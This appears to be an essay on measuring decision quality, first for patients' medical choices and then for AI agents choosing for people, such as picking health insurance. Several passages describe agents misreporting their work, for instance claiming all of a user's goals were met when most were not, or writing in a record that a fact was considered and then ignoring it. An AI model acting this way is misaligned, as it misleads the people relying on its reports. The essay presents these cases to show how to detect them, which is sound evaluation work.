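The developers also measure what happened between patient and clinician, using their four-question Shared Decision Making Process scale. Patients report whether the clinician explained that there was a choice, how much the two discussed the reasons for the treatment, how much they discussed the reasons against it, and whether the clinician asked what the patient wanted. In Sepucha and colleagues' 2013 scoring, a patient gets one point for each "yes" and one for each discussion she rates as "a lot" or "some", for a total of 0 to 4.

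Unlike a knowledge test, the scale works for almost any medical decision with little rewording. But its questions have to be about a specific decision. When the group asked patients about "decisions you have made in the last year", the answers bunched near the top of the scale.

The evidence that the scale measures what it should is fairly good. Retest ICCs were between 0.7 and 0.8 for several versions. For 12 of 15 medical decisions, patients with higher scores were more likely to say they would make the same choice again. In breast cancer, the group compared patients' reports with tape recordings of the consultations, and the two generally agreed. This check is more convincing than the link between scores and willingness to make the same choice again, because it does not rely on two answers from the same patient.

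In the depression study, however, matched patients averaged 2.18 and unmatched patients 2.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reason may be that the scale does not measure what happened after the conversation. A doctor who asks a patient whether she wants antidepressants gets a point even if he then talks her into taking them. Another patient can ask for a prescription and get it in two minutes without discussion, and her treatment will match what she wanted.

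The scale may also have had little good discussion to detect. About 81% of the depression patients recalled discussing options, but only 20% recalled much talk about the reasons for medicine and 9% about the reasons against it. (With 70% asked for their preference, these figures imply an average of 1.8 points under the 2013 scoring, not the 2.13 that Brodney and colleagues report. They may have given partial credit for some answers.)

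In the survey at the four hospitals, joint replacement patients had lower process scores than spine patients (2.2 compared with 2.8) but passed as informed and matched far more often. Perhaps more of them had already decided on surgery before they met the surgeon, or perhaps the questions about joints were easier than those about spines. Either way, a hospital that used only one measure would see a problem in joint replacement if it measured conversations and in spine surgery if it measured decisions.

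### What decision aids change

The best evidence on whether an institution can raise its scores comes from randomised trials of decision aids, which show clearly that patients' knowledge can be improved. The Cochrane review, which pools these trials across all of medicine, found an average gain of about 15 points out of 100 in the 55 trials that Sepucha and colleagues cited in 2011, and about 13 points in its 2017 edition. The 14-point gain in the Canadian hip and knee trial was therefore typical.

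*Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report* (Stacey, Hawker and colleagues, 2014) describes another Canadian trial, in which patients received a decision aid and their surgeons received a report on what the patients preferred. Patients in the intervention group averaged 71% on the knowledge test, compared with 47% under usual care. The two Canadian trials share several researchers and may share some patients, so they should not count as two fully independent results.

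Decision aids may also improve the match between patients' values and their choices, but this is less certain. According to Brodney and colleagues, the 2017 Cochrane review found that aids lead more people to choose options in line with their informed values. But many trials measured this with versions of the Multidimensional Measure that never compared values with choices. For hip and knee replacement, a 2021 systematic review found that aids improve decision quality, but rated that evidence as low to very low certainty.

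Sepucha and colleagues' 2017 study of routine orthopedic care has a much more confident title, which states that decision aids improve decision quality and reduce surgical rates. It was a cohort study, so patients who got an aid may have differed from those who did not. Pedersen and colleagues quote the study's average knowledge scores as 41 with an aid and 40 without. A one-point difference is hard to reconcile with the title, unless the improvement came almost entirely from better matching or the quoted scores date from before patients saw the aid.

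### The Danish trial

Pedersen and colleagues made the informed, patient-centered decision the main outcome of a trial. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons in two Danish hospital departments, half to use a decision aid with their patients and half to continue as usual. Randomising surgeons instead of patients makes sense here, because a surgeon trained to use the aid would find it hard to set that training aside with patients in the comparison group.

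The aid was a booklet that the surgeon and patient went through together during the consultation. It had cards with the advantages and disadvantages of surgery and of other treatment, simple statistics and patients' stories. Surgeons in the aid group had three hours of training. One week after the consultation, patients answered five knowledge questions and said which treatment they preferred. The researchers took the treatment each patient received from medical records six months after the consultation. They analysed 581 patients, 272 in the aid group and 309 in the usual-care group.

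| | With the aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and matched (passed) | 43% | 44% |
| Matched but not informed | 27% | 29% |
| Informed but not matched | 15% | 14% |
| Neither | 15% | 12% |
| Preferred surgery | 65% | 76% |
| Preferred other treatment | 20% | 10% |
| Unsure | 15% | 13% |
| Surgery scheduled at enrolment | 65% | 87% |
| Had surgery within six months | 79% | 88% |

The aid made no visible difference to the pass rate. Patients in the two groups also gave similar reports of the conversation. On a five-question process score from 0 to 100, the aid group averaged 63 and the usual-care group 60. On CollaboRATE, a short survey about how much effort clinicians made to inform and listen to the patient, 35% of the aid group and 32% of the usual-care group gave the top rating to every question. Consultations with the aid took 3.9 minutes longer, about 29 minutes instead of 25,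 and surgeons did not get faster with practice.

Pedersen and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. The confidence interval for the relative pass rate ran from 0.7 to 1.2, so if 44% of patients pass under usual care, the true rate with the aid could be anywhere from about 31% to 53%. The trial can't rule out a 9-point improvement, which many hospitals would consider worth four minutes of a surgeon's time.

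### Why the pass rate stayed the same

The flat pass rate looks odd given the difference in scheduled surgery, 65% compared with 87%. It is unclear why an aid that changed what so many patients did would not also change the quality of their decisions.

The share of patients whose treatment matched their preference was similar in the two groups, at 71% with the aid and 74% under usual care, partly because a match counts the same whichever treatment the patient wanted. In the aid group, 60% of patients preferred surgery and had it, compared with 72% under usual care, but 11% preferred other treatment and did not have surgery, compared with 2%. A measure of decision quality should not rise whenever fewer patients have surgery, because it would then only be measuring surgery rates.

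The pass rate also did not depend on the 22-point difference in scheduled surgery, because the researchers compared preferences with the treatment patients had received by six months. By then the difference in surgery had shrunk to 9 points and could have been due to chance. Many patients in the aid group had evidently put off surgery rather than refused it. A patient who preferred exercise at one week and had her knee replaced at five months counts as a mismatch, even if she changed her mind because exercise didn't help.

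The knowledge test was another weak point. Its five questions allow only six scores. Pedersen and colleagues describe the threshold as more than 60%, which means at least four right answers, so a patient who went from one right answer to three would have learned a lot without passing. The measure endorsed in the United States requires 60% or more, so three are enough. The pass rate may have hidden some improvement. In the aid group, 38% of patients scored in the highest of the three reported bands, compared with 32% under usual care, and fewer scored in the middle band. These differences could be due to chance, but a longer test scored as an average would have been more likely to detect a real one.

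The choice of questions also matters, because the five-question form hardly covers the alternatives to surgery. The booklet described them, but a patient who learned from it that exercise might help her would not have scored any higher for it. If the aid led people to postpone surgery by teaching them about the alternatives, this test was badly suited to showing it.

Counting unsure patients as mismatched lowered the pass rate in both groups, but it doesn't explain why the aid group did no better than the usual-care group. Unsure patients made up about half of all mismatches. Without them, 84% of patients in the aid group and 85% in the usual-care group got what they preferred.

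More troublingly, the two groups may have differed from the start. The surgeons enrolled their own patients and knew which group they were in. Pedersen and colleagues warn that heavy workloads and staff turnover may have made enrolment selective. Knee patients in the aid group rated their health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 under usual care. Healthier patients need surgery less, so the difference in scheduled operations may partly reflect who joined the trial. Each group also had only ten surgeons, so one group could by chance have had more surgeons who operate readily. The surgeons' rates of surgery before the trial would help show whether it did.

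Selective enrolment could also have hidden a benefit from the booklet. If surgeons who had the booklet mainly enrolled undecided patients, the aid group faced harder decisions than the usual-care group, and an equal pass rate would suggest that the booklet helped. The results can't confirm this, and the opposite bias is also possible.

Pedersen and colleagues offer two more explanations. The first is that Danish patients usually see a GP and a physiotherapist for a long time before they reach a surgeon, so they may already be well informed and have made up their minds. This can't fully explain the result, because 42% of both groups failed the knowledge test. The second, more persuasive explanation is that patients saw the booklet only during the consultation, with little time to think. In the 2011 Canadian trial, patients took a video and booklet home and answered the questions about a week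 later.

Knowing the facts also did little to help patients get the treatment they wanted. In the aid group, about 74% of informed patients had a matching treatment, compared with about 64% of the others. Under usual care, the figures were about 76% and 71%. Most patients who did not pass overall had failed the knowledge test. If every patient in the aid group had passed that test and the matches had stayed the same, the overall pass rate would have risen from 43% to about 71%. If every patient had received a matching treatment and knowledge had stayed the same, it would have reached only 58%. A hospital that reports only the overall pass rate does not show this difference, so it should also publish the separate rates for knowledge and matching treatment.

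### Using the scores to judge hospitals

Sepucha and colleagues designed the instruments partly for audit. In the hip and knee paper, they propose that a hospital periodically survey everyone who saw a specialist about joint replacement in the past six months, including people who decided against surgery. The breast surgery instrument is meant for comparing cancer centres or individual clinicians.

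Most large-scale use so far has been in research. The 2007 DECISIONS study, a telephone survey of more than 3,000 American adults, included early versions of several instruments and found fairly low knowledge about surgery for osteoarthritis. A 2009 survey covered more than 2,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, who had recently had operations such as prostate or heart surgery. Researchers have also tested a version of the process questions for CAHPS, a family of standard American surveys of patients' experience. The survey at the four hospitals comes closest to a routine audit.

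That survey also points to a problem for audits. If results vary mainly between surgeons, a useful audit has to compare surgeons, but few have enough patients for that. In the Danish trial, the median surgeon contributed 29 patients. If a surgeon's true pass rate is 44%, the rate among 29 patients can easily fall anywhere from about 26% to 62% by chance. Several years of data might be enough to identify a surgeon who is doing badly, but a yearly ranking would mostly reflect luck.

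Endorsement by the National Quality Forum makes the hip and knee measure a candidate for public reporting or payment, but does not by itself tie money to a score. None of the uses that Sepucha and colleagues describe ties a hospital's payment or accreditation to its score. The closest to high stakes was their pilot in which patients could not proceed to an operation without stating a clear preference for it. That rule protects a patient who is unsure, but it also gives everyone a reason to produce the answer that lets surgery go ahead. A patient in pain who knows that hesitation will delay her surgery is likely to state a clear preference even if she is unsure, and her surgeon has no reason to discourage her.

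Knowledge scores are open to a similar problem, teaching to the test. A hospital could raise its score by telling every patient the answers to the five questions and little else. This would not be hard, since Sepucha and colleagues' 2013 memorandum contains the questions and the correct answers.

There is no direct evidence that any hospital has raised its scores by teaching patients only the answers, but trials show how strongly scores depend on what patients have just been told. In the Canadian trial, 74% of patients who had the decision aid knew the rate of serious complications, compared with 44% of those who didn't, and 72% knew how long recovery takes, compared with 41%. Patients should learn these facts, so the gains are welcome, but a hospital that taught only the answers might get similar gains.

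Scores rose only slightly in the depression study, where the researchers wrote the questions separately from the aid. This is weak evidence that scores rise less when the teaching matches the test less closely. An auditor could test this properly by keeping a larger pool of questions, changing the selection each year, and including some that ask patients to apply a fact to their own case. If a hospital's scores rose on the published questions but not on the new ones, its patients would have learned the answers to the published questions but little else about their options.

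## What knowledge and concordance would mean for an AI agent's decision

Researchers scoring a patient's decision can put all their questions to one person. An AI agent gathers some or all of the facts for its principal and may also make the choice, so anyone scoring the decision must first choose whose knowledge to test.

Suppose a self-employed woman with asthma needs health insurance for next year. Plan A costs $300 a month and has a $6,000 deductible, the amount she must pay for her care before the insurer pays anything. Plan B costs $480 a month and has a $1,000 deductible. If each insurer pays everything above the deductible, Plan A is cheaper if her medical bills for the year are under $3,160, and Plan B is cheaper if they are higher. Her lung specialist accepts only Plan B. The decision is preference-sensitive because the better plan depends on how she weighs a lower monthly cost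 against the risk of a large bill and the loss of her doctor.

An agent could explain the plans and leave the choice to her, propose one plan for her to approve, or enrol her in a plan without asking.

| What the agent does | Whose knowledge to test | Whose goals count | How much of a DQI carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises, and she decides | Hers | Hers | Nearly all of it |
| Proposes, and she approves | The agent's about all the plans, and hers about the proposed plan and what she gives up | Hers, rated before she sees the proposal | The questions, but her approval can't count as a match |
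| Decides alone | The agent's about the plans, and hers about what she has delegated | Hers, rated before the agent starts | The two attributes, but both need new measures |

In every row, only her goals count. The company that runs the agent may have goals too, such as earning a commission from an insurer, but they should have no weight in a concordance score.

### The agent advises and the person decides

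Here the woman is like a patient with a decision aid. Developers could build the instrument the way Sepucha's group does, with insurance brokers in place of clinicians. One question might be how much she would pay under Plan A towards a $10,000 hospital stay. She would rate goals such as "keep my monthly cost low" and "keep my current doctors" from 0 to 10, and researchers would check which plan she joined. The agent's own knowledge matters only through what she learns from it, so if she leaves the conversation believing that Plan A has no deductible, it doesn't help that the agent had the right figure.

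One change is that researchers would have to keep each person's conversation with the chatbot to find out what they learned from it, because a chatbot, unlike a booklet, gives different people different answers.

Trials of AI decision aids have rarely measured both knowledge and concordance. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, which used the knee version of the DQI. They randomly assigned patients at a clinic in Texas to educational material alone or to the same material plus questions about their preferences and a personal prediction of the benefits and risks of a knee replacement. The AI was a statistical model trained on data from more than 700,000 earlier patients, not a chatbot. Among the 201 patients analysed, treatment matched preference for 91% of those with the full aid and 76% of those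 with education alone, although similar shares of the two groups had surgery.

The headline result of that trial is a "decision quality" score of 84.4 against 71.4, but it covers only the questions about the conversation, which Sepucha's group treats as a separate measure. Jayakumar and colleagues left out the knowledge questions, partly to spare patients a long test and partly because the questions concentrate on surgery and cover little about the alternatives. That criticism is fair, but without a knowledge score we can't tell whether the patients who got what they wanted also understood it. The patients' accounts of the conversation are also less trustworthy than the treatment records, because the patients and surgeons knew who had the full aid and the two surgeons co-wrote the paper.

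Other trials measured knowledge without concordance. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes one by Aydin and colleagues on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than patients whose doctors led the consent discussion, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a pilot trial of a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer. Chatbot users scored 33 out of 100 on decisional conflict, compared with 53 in the comparison group, but the two groups' knowledge scores were nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10. The pilot was too small to be conclusive, but its results fit the earlier finding that people can feel much better informed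 without knowing much more.

It is therefore a pity that decisional conflict remains a popular outcome. *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* describes a trial that assigned patients to use ChatGPT before the visit, after it or not at all, with the stated aim of measuring the effect on decisional conflict. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google researchers report that an agent designed to help people prepare for a medical appointment made them feel more prepared, but that how helpful users found it was independent of the clinical quality of its guidance. So a user's rating of an adviser can't replace a test of what the user learned.

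Simulations allow a stricter test of concordance, because the researchers know which option suits the simulated person. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), an agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then presents a report on some products, from which the shopper picks one. She starts without opinions on many features and can choose only by the features she has formed an opinion on. The agent and shopper succeed if she picks the target product. This measures concordance, but a shopper who has not learned enough will fail. In the insurance example, if the agent never mentions that doctors accept some plans and refuse others, the woman will probably choose on price. The simulated shoppers were easier to help than real ones because they never forgot a preference, yet leading models still failed to help them develop their preferences.

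### The agent proposes and the person approves

Suppose instead that the agent searches 40 plans, sends the woman a summary of Plan A and asks her to approve it, and she does. This is a success by the stated-preference match, because she received the plan she approved. But the agent didn't show her the other 39 plans, so her approval is about as informative as that of a patient whose surgeon mentions only lumpectomy.

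As with patients, a fair test would record how the user rates her goals before she hears a recommendation. It would then compare those ratings with both the proposed plan and the best plan the agent rejected. If she prefers the rejected plan as soon as she sees it, the proposal was a mismatch even though she approved it.

The agent and the woman need separate knowledge tests. The agent has to know the facts that separate 40 plans, but the woman needs only enough to judge the proposal. She should know the most she could have to pay in a bad year, whether she can keep her specialist, and what the main alternative would have given her. Three or four questions would cover this.

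A knowledge test still makes sense for someone who uses an agent to avoid reading about insurance, though that may be a sensible wish. If she approves whatever plan the agent proposes without knowing what it is, the agent is in effect deciding alone, and researchers should score the decision that way. To estimate how often this happens, they could show people trial proposals that plainly violate their goals, such as a plan that excludes the one doctor a person insisted on keeping, and count how many people approve them.

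### What the agent knew and what it used

If the agent enrols the woman without asking her, the agent needs to know both deductibles before the choice, but she doesn't. "Know" here means only that the agent can produce the fact and act on it.

The obvious method is to give the agent a knowledge test like the ones patients take. This has some advantages over testing patients, because researchers can ask the questions at the moment of decision and put them to a separate copy of the agent, so the test doesn't influence the choice. But the scores would probably be high and not very informative. An agent that still has the plan documents in its working text will find Plan A's $6,000 deductible when asked, but it may not have looked for that figure before then.

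The agent's record is better evidence. It may include the pages the agent opened, the calculations it ran and the reasoning it wrote down. Suppose the agent answers every question about the plans correctly, including the one about the deductible, but the record shows that it ignored the deductible, sorted the plans by monthly premium and took the cheapest. A DQI can't detect this in a patient, because nobody can inspect how she reached her decision. With an agent, researchers can at least check whether it opened the page with the deductible, used the figure to compare the plans and chose according to the result.

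*InsurAgent* (2025) reports a "knowledge-to-action gap" of this kind in language models that simulated people deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Because the models were imitating buyers rather than choosing for a principal, the finding shows only that a model's choices may not reflect its knowledge.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) gives a closer example, in which an agent must decide whether to buy a renters' insurance policy. The user sets four conditions: a premium of at most $45 a month, a term of at least 18 months, cover for electronics and musical instruments, and a deductible below $500. The genuine documents show that the policy meets all four, so the agent should buy it. The test also includes three misleading items, among them a cashback offer and a false limited-time discount, meant to push the agent into asking the insurer for needless verification. In the successful runs, the agent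 found the one item that settled the decision, ignored the misleading ones and stopped. The score measures concordance with the user's conditions, but the record also shows which fact the agent relied on.

An agent can write in its record that it considered the deductible and then choose as if it hadn't, so a firmer check is to change the deductible and see whether the choice changes. Sometimes the website doesn't provide the fact an agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites with the agent's task held fixed, opens with an agent that has read everything a resort shows for certain dates and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. In that case, the correct answer to a question about the total price would be that the agent doesn't know.

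An agent's knowledge test should therefore accept "I am not sure" as an answer. An agent that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look for more information, ask its principal or turn the offer down. At the same resort, the cancellation rule was stated exactly, and the agent could decline on that basis alone, without working out the price.

### Rubrics for one case at a time

Everyone facing the same decision answers the same DQI questions. This works for knee replacement, where nearly all patients need to know about recovery and complications. It works less well for an agent choosing insurance, because one customer needs to know whether a particular lung specialist accepts Plan A, which is irrelevant to the next.

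AI developers already write criteria case by case. OpenAI's HealthBench, as the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries took part in its development. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this type to train a model as well as to grade it. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a good reference answer to work from. In one version of the method, a second model judged whether a response met each criterion, and the score was:

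rubric score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which a response met by avoiding a common error, had a weight of 0.9.

Unlike a DQI's knowledge score, this formula weights facts by importance, but it still lets one fact make up for another. A rubric for the insurance choice might have two essential criteria (the agent finds the deductibles, and it checks that the specialist accepts the plan), one important criterion (it compares the total cost in a bad year) and one optional criterion (it looks at dental cover). An agent that misses only the specialist check would score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 3.0, or 67%. It would pass at the 60% threshold for joint replacement, but the woman could lose her doctor. As with patients, requiring certain facts would be safer than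 relying on a total score.

Case-specific criteria seem worth the effort. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back from training, the model trained with them scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8%), and rubrics generated without a reference answer did worse (32.0%). In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria also did worse, which Gunjal and colleagues say is because it missed what each prompt required. The same small model was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring tendencies.

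These rubrics measure the quality of an answer. They partly measure knowledge, since many criteria concern facts, but a model can write an accurate answer about two insurance plans without choosing either. The scores also don't depend on what a particular principal rated as important. The same is true of the criteria in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which cover whether an AI-generated business decision satisfies its constraints, whether there is agreement on it, whether managers can act on it and how well the AI justifies it. Satisfying constraints is part of concordance if the constraints come from the principal, but an AI can give a good justification for the wrong choice.

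Rubrics can nevertheless grade reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a reward for the right final answer provides no information about the reasoning behind it, and describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical work. A rubric applied to an agent's record could therefore distinguish a well-reasoned match from a lucky one, which a DQI can't do.

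### Goals the principal has, and goals the agent infers

To measure concordance for an agent that decides alone, researchers should ask the principal to rate her goals before the agent starts. Say the woman rates "keep my monthly cost low" 5, "avoid a large unexpected bill" 9 and "keep my specialist" 10, but she writes to the agent only that she would like a cheap plan. The agent infers one goal, enrols her in Plan A and reports that it has met her needs.

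By the agent's account, it satisfied 100% of her goals, but when the goals are weighted by her ratings, it satisfied 21% (5 of 24 points). Plan B would have satisfied the other two goals, which make up the remaining 79%. This calculation is crude, but it avoids the circularity of the regression method because its weights come from her and not from what other customers bought.

The agent's only error in the insurance example was failing to find out what she wanted. A different agent might learn all three of her goals and still pick Plan A. These two failures have different remedies, so they need separate scores. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), in which agents plan trips for several people at once, scores them separately. One score is the percentage of the travellers' preferences that the agent correctly collected in conversation. The agent in the insurance example would score one out of three.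 Another score adds up how well the final itinerary suits each traveller, from +2 for strongly satisfying a preference to −2 for strongly violating it.

An agent's claim that it has taken someone's goals into account deserves little trust. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two medical cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Yet their recommendations shifted by an average of only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness, compared with when no preference was stated. When a statement implied a direction, the recommendation moved that way 63% to 100% of the time.

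A small shift can be appropriate, because a model whose usual recommendation is already cautious has little room to move for a patient who wants caution. Nobody established how large the right shift would have been. The study also used only two cases, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations. But these limitations don't easily explain why the models always acknowledged the patient's values yet only sometimes shifted their recommendations in the expected direction. When Basu told one model to list the patient's values before reasoning, its recommendations shifted slightly less than they had without that instruction.

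### How well agents follow stated preferences

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for the insurance example. GPT-5, GPT-4 and an older system that reasons from stored cases each chose among four plan options for three invented people: Alex, who avoids risk; Chad, who accepts it; and Brie, who is in between. Across 1,000 scenarios for each person, each system chose the "correct" plan about 89% of the time.

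The two language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, so given that average, they must have been right only about 70% of the time for Brie, whose risk tolerance is moderate. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. Brie may well be a more typical customer than Alex or Chad. The test measures concordance with a single goal that the researchers gave the model directly, and the answer key came from a neural network trained on a labelled dataset, not from people choosing insurance.

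Agents do much worse when they have to find out the preferences themselves. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models book travel for simulated users who revealed their wishes gradually and indirectly. On average, the bookings met all of a user's preferences about 20% of the time. In the main test, no model drew out more than about 26% of the preferences by asking.

Another result from that benchmark shows why researchers should score inferred goals and final choices separately. When models could offer several options for each booking and only the best one counted, GPT-4o had the highest score (0.71 out of 1), although it had learned only 15% of the preferences. It scored 0.33 when it could offer only one option. An agent that lists enough hotels will include a suitable one without understanding the traveller. Such a list would not help the woman choosing insurance, because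 she can join only one plan.

Those models date from mid-2025. *AcCoRD* (2026) is more recent and uses more realistic preferences, with 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. Its categories are easy to translate to insurance:

- The woman has a firm requirement that she forgot to mention, such as keeping her specialist.
- She would like dental cover but could do without it.
- She wants a plan for $200 a month with no deductible, which doesn't exist, so the agent has to negotiate.
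- She hadn't thought about cover abroad until the agent showed her a plan that includes it.

If an agent achieves the user's basic goal, its outcome score is the average of its scores on the individual preferences:

outcome score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of preferences, and each r runs from 0 (unmet) to 1 (met), with partial credit for an unmet preference on which the user is flexible. A stricter measure counts only the cases in which every preference scores 1. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, achieved this in less than 30% of cases. The models had the most trouble with impossible wishes and with preferences that emerged midway. Explicitly telling them to reason about what they didn't know about the user made no real difference.

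The strict measure may understate how well agents do. If an agent had an 80% chance of meeting each of six preferences, independently of the others, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. But an average score would not show when a single missed preference ruins the choice, so both scores are useful. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

Several benchmarks have the agent work from a saved profile as well as from conversation. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the shopper's needs are spread over the request, the profile and her answers to the agent's questions. *AgenticShop* (2026) draws its profiles from people's purchase histories, which brings back some of the circularity problem, because the woman may have had a high-deductible plan last year only because it was the one she could afford. *Trip+* (2026) sensibly treats a budget as a firm limit only if the traveller states it,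 not if a price range is merely inferred from the profile. But its evaluator derives softer preferences from the profile by hidden rules, so an agent can score well by guessing what the evaluator would infer, whether or not a real traveller would agree.

All of these benchmarks measure concordance, and in those with simulated users, a script fixes the users' goals. Real patients in the retests did not always rate a goal the same way twice, so even a perfect agent would sometimes disagree with what its principal says a month later. Searches of arXiv and PubMed in October 2026 found no study that had applied a DQI to an AI agent's own decisions.

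### Competence and consent

A patient's knowledge helps her choose well, and it is also part of what makes her consent valid. If a surgeon removes the breast of a woman who thought she was having a lumpectomy, he has wronged her, even if a mastectomy would have suited her goals better. An agent's knowledge doesn't have this moral importance. When an agent chooses a woman's health insurance, she is the one who will pay the deductible or lose her doctor, and the agent has only the authority she gave it. Its knowledge of Plan B doesn't make her any better informed about what she has bought.

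This is the main difference between the medical case and the AI one, and it limits what an agent's knowledge score can show. The score can still measure the agent's competence, as an exam can measure an insurance broker's, but a broker's exam result doesn't show that the client has consented. A decision report that gave a single knowledge score of 95%, without saying that it was the agent's, could lead readers to mistake it for evidence of the user's consent.

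The loss is smaller than it may seem, because a DQI doesn't establish consent for patients either. A high score doesn't show that a patient agreed freely, or even that she agreed before the operation.

If the agent decides alone, the woman's consent has to come earlier, when she hands over the decision. At that point she needs to know how much the agent may spend, whether it can commit her for a whole year, which goals it has on file, whether it will send her medical details to insurers, how often it makes mistakes and whether she can cancel, but she doesn't need to know each plan's deductible. Researchers could turn the points she needs to know into a short knowledge test for principals, with its own pass mark.

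Some of the necessary records already exist. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes protocols for purchases by agents that record what the person authorised. Such a record might show that the woman agreed to any plan under $500 a month, but not whether she realised that choosing a plan within that limit could mean losing her specialist.

How much she should have to understand depends on how serious a mistake would be for her. If she can cancel the plan within a month, she can reasonably let the agent choose with little more than a spending limit. If the plan binds her for a year, the agent should at least show her a proposal and check that she knows what she would be giving up.

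## Testing whether an agent's choices follow the goals it was given

An agent can know every fact about two insurance plans and enrol its principal in the one that suits her without using her goals, because it may pick that plan for everyone. Sepucha's group validated their instruments by writing down what should be true if the instruments worked, then checking whether it was. Researchers can adapt most of those checks to agents, and can also run a check on agents that they could never run on patients.

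### The medical checks, adapted

To test known-groups validity, researchers can run the same agent on the same cases with and without the file of plan documents. Its knowledge score should be much higher with the file. If it scores 90% without the file, the questions probably test general knowledge of insurance rather than what the agent found out about these plans. Because only the file changes, this comparison is cleaner than the one between clinicians and patients, who differ in many ways besides knowledge.

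Retesting is also easier with agents. Patients need several weeks to forget their earlier answers, but an agent with no memory of the first run can repeat a case immediately. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 50 clinical dilemmas ten times each. Every dilemma had two medically reasonable recommendations. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The 25 physicians who took the same test often disagreed with one another, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each physician answered only once, so these results don't show that physicians are less consistent than models. High retest reliability also doesn't show that an agent follows the goals it was given, because an agent that always picked Plan A would have perfect reliability.

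Researchers should also reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave three models the records of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery that doctors can either treat or monitor. When the researchers rewrote the clinician's description as the patient's own account, with the same clinical facts, Gemini 3 Pro recommended treatment for 21 patients instead of 32. ChatGPT-5.4 recommended treatment for 29 patients both times, but it stopped recommending it for four patients and started recommending it for four others. Researchers therefore need to compare answers case by case, because totals can hide such changes.

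The same study shows why researchers should compare an agent with the simple rule of always choosing the most common option. The hospital's specialists had recommended watching the aneurysm in 49 of the 67 cases, or 73%. Given the clinician's description, the three models agreed with the specialists in 72% to 75% of cases, so a program that always recommended watching would have agreed with them about as often. The models had some ability to tell which patients the specialists would treat, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.46, but the agreement rates alone don't show this.

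Content review should include the people affected by the decision as well as experts. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 draft cases they reviewed for Chandak and colleagues, most of which a language model had written, so expert review matters. But clinicians and patients disagreed widely about the key goals in breast surgery, and insurance brokers may misjudge their customers' goals in the same way. People who have had a claim refused or lost a doctor when they changed plans should help choose the goals.

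### Changing only the goals

None of these checks shows whether the principal's goals affect the agent's choice. To find out, researchers can hold the case fixed, change only the stated goals, and see whether the choice changes. For two options, the result is:

shift = (% choosing A when the goals favour A) − (% choosing A when the goals favour B)

An agent that ignores goals has a shift of 0, and one that always follows them has a shift of 100. A negative shift means the agent tends to do the opposite of what its principals want.

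Suppose three agents each choose between Plan A and Plan B for the same 100 users, 80 of whom have goals that favour Plan A. The first agent always picks Plan A. The second follows each user's goals 75% of the time. The third looks only at age and picks Plan A for everyone under 50 and Plan B for everyone else. Of the 80 users whose goals favour Plan A, 72 are under 50, and of the 20 whose goals favour Plan B, 18 are 50 or older.

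| Invented agent | Concordance | Chooses A when all goals favour A | Chooses A when all goals favour B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks Plan A | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follows goals 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| Chooses by age | 90% | 74% | 74% | 0 |

The only agent that uses goals has the lowest concordance score. Correcting for the most common option would show that the first agent ignores goals, but it would miss the third, which would have a kappa of 0.72. The third agent is like the chemotherapy model, which predicted treatment from age and tumour type. Real patients' goals are correlated with their clinical features, so researchers can't easily tell which of them led to the treatment. With an agent, researchers can present the same 45-year-old user twice with opposite goals, which they can't do with a real patient. Any consistent difference between the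 two sets of choices must then come from the goals.

All 100 users need goals favouring Plan A in one set of runs and goals favouring Plan B in the other. If researchers simply reversed each user's goals, so that 80 users now favoured Plan B, the second agent's overall rate of choosing Plan A would fall from 65% to 35%, which understates how closely the agent follows goals. With 100 users and one run for each version of a user's goals, a measured shift of 50 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points.

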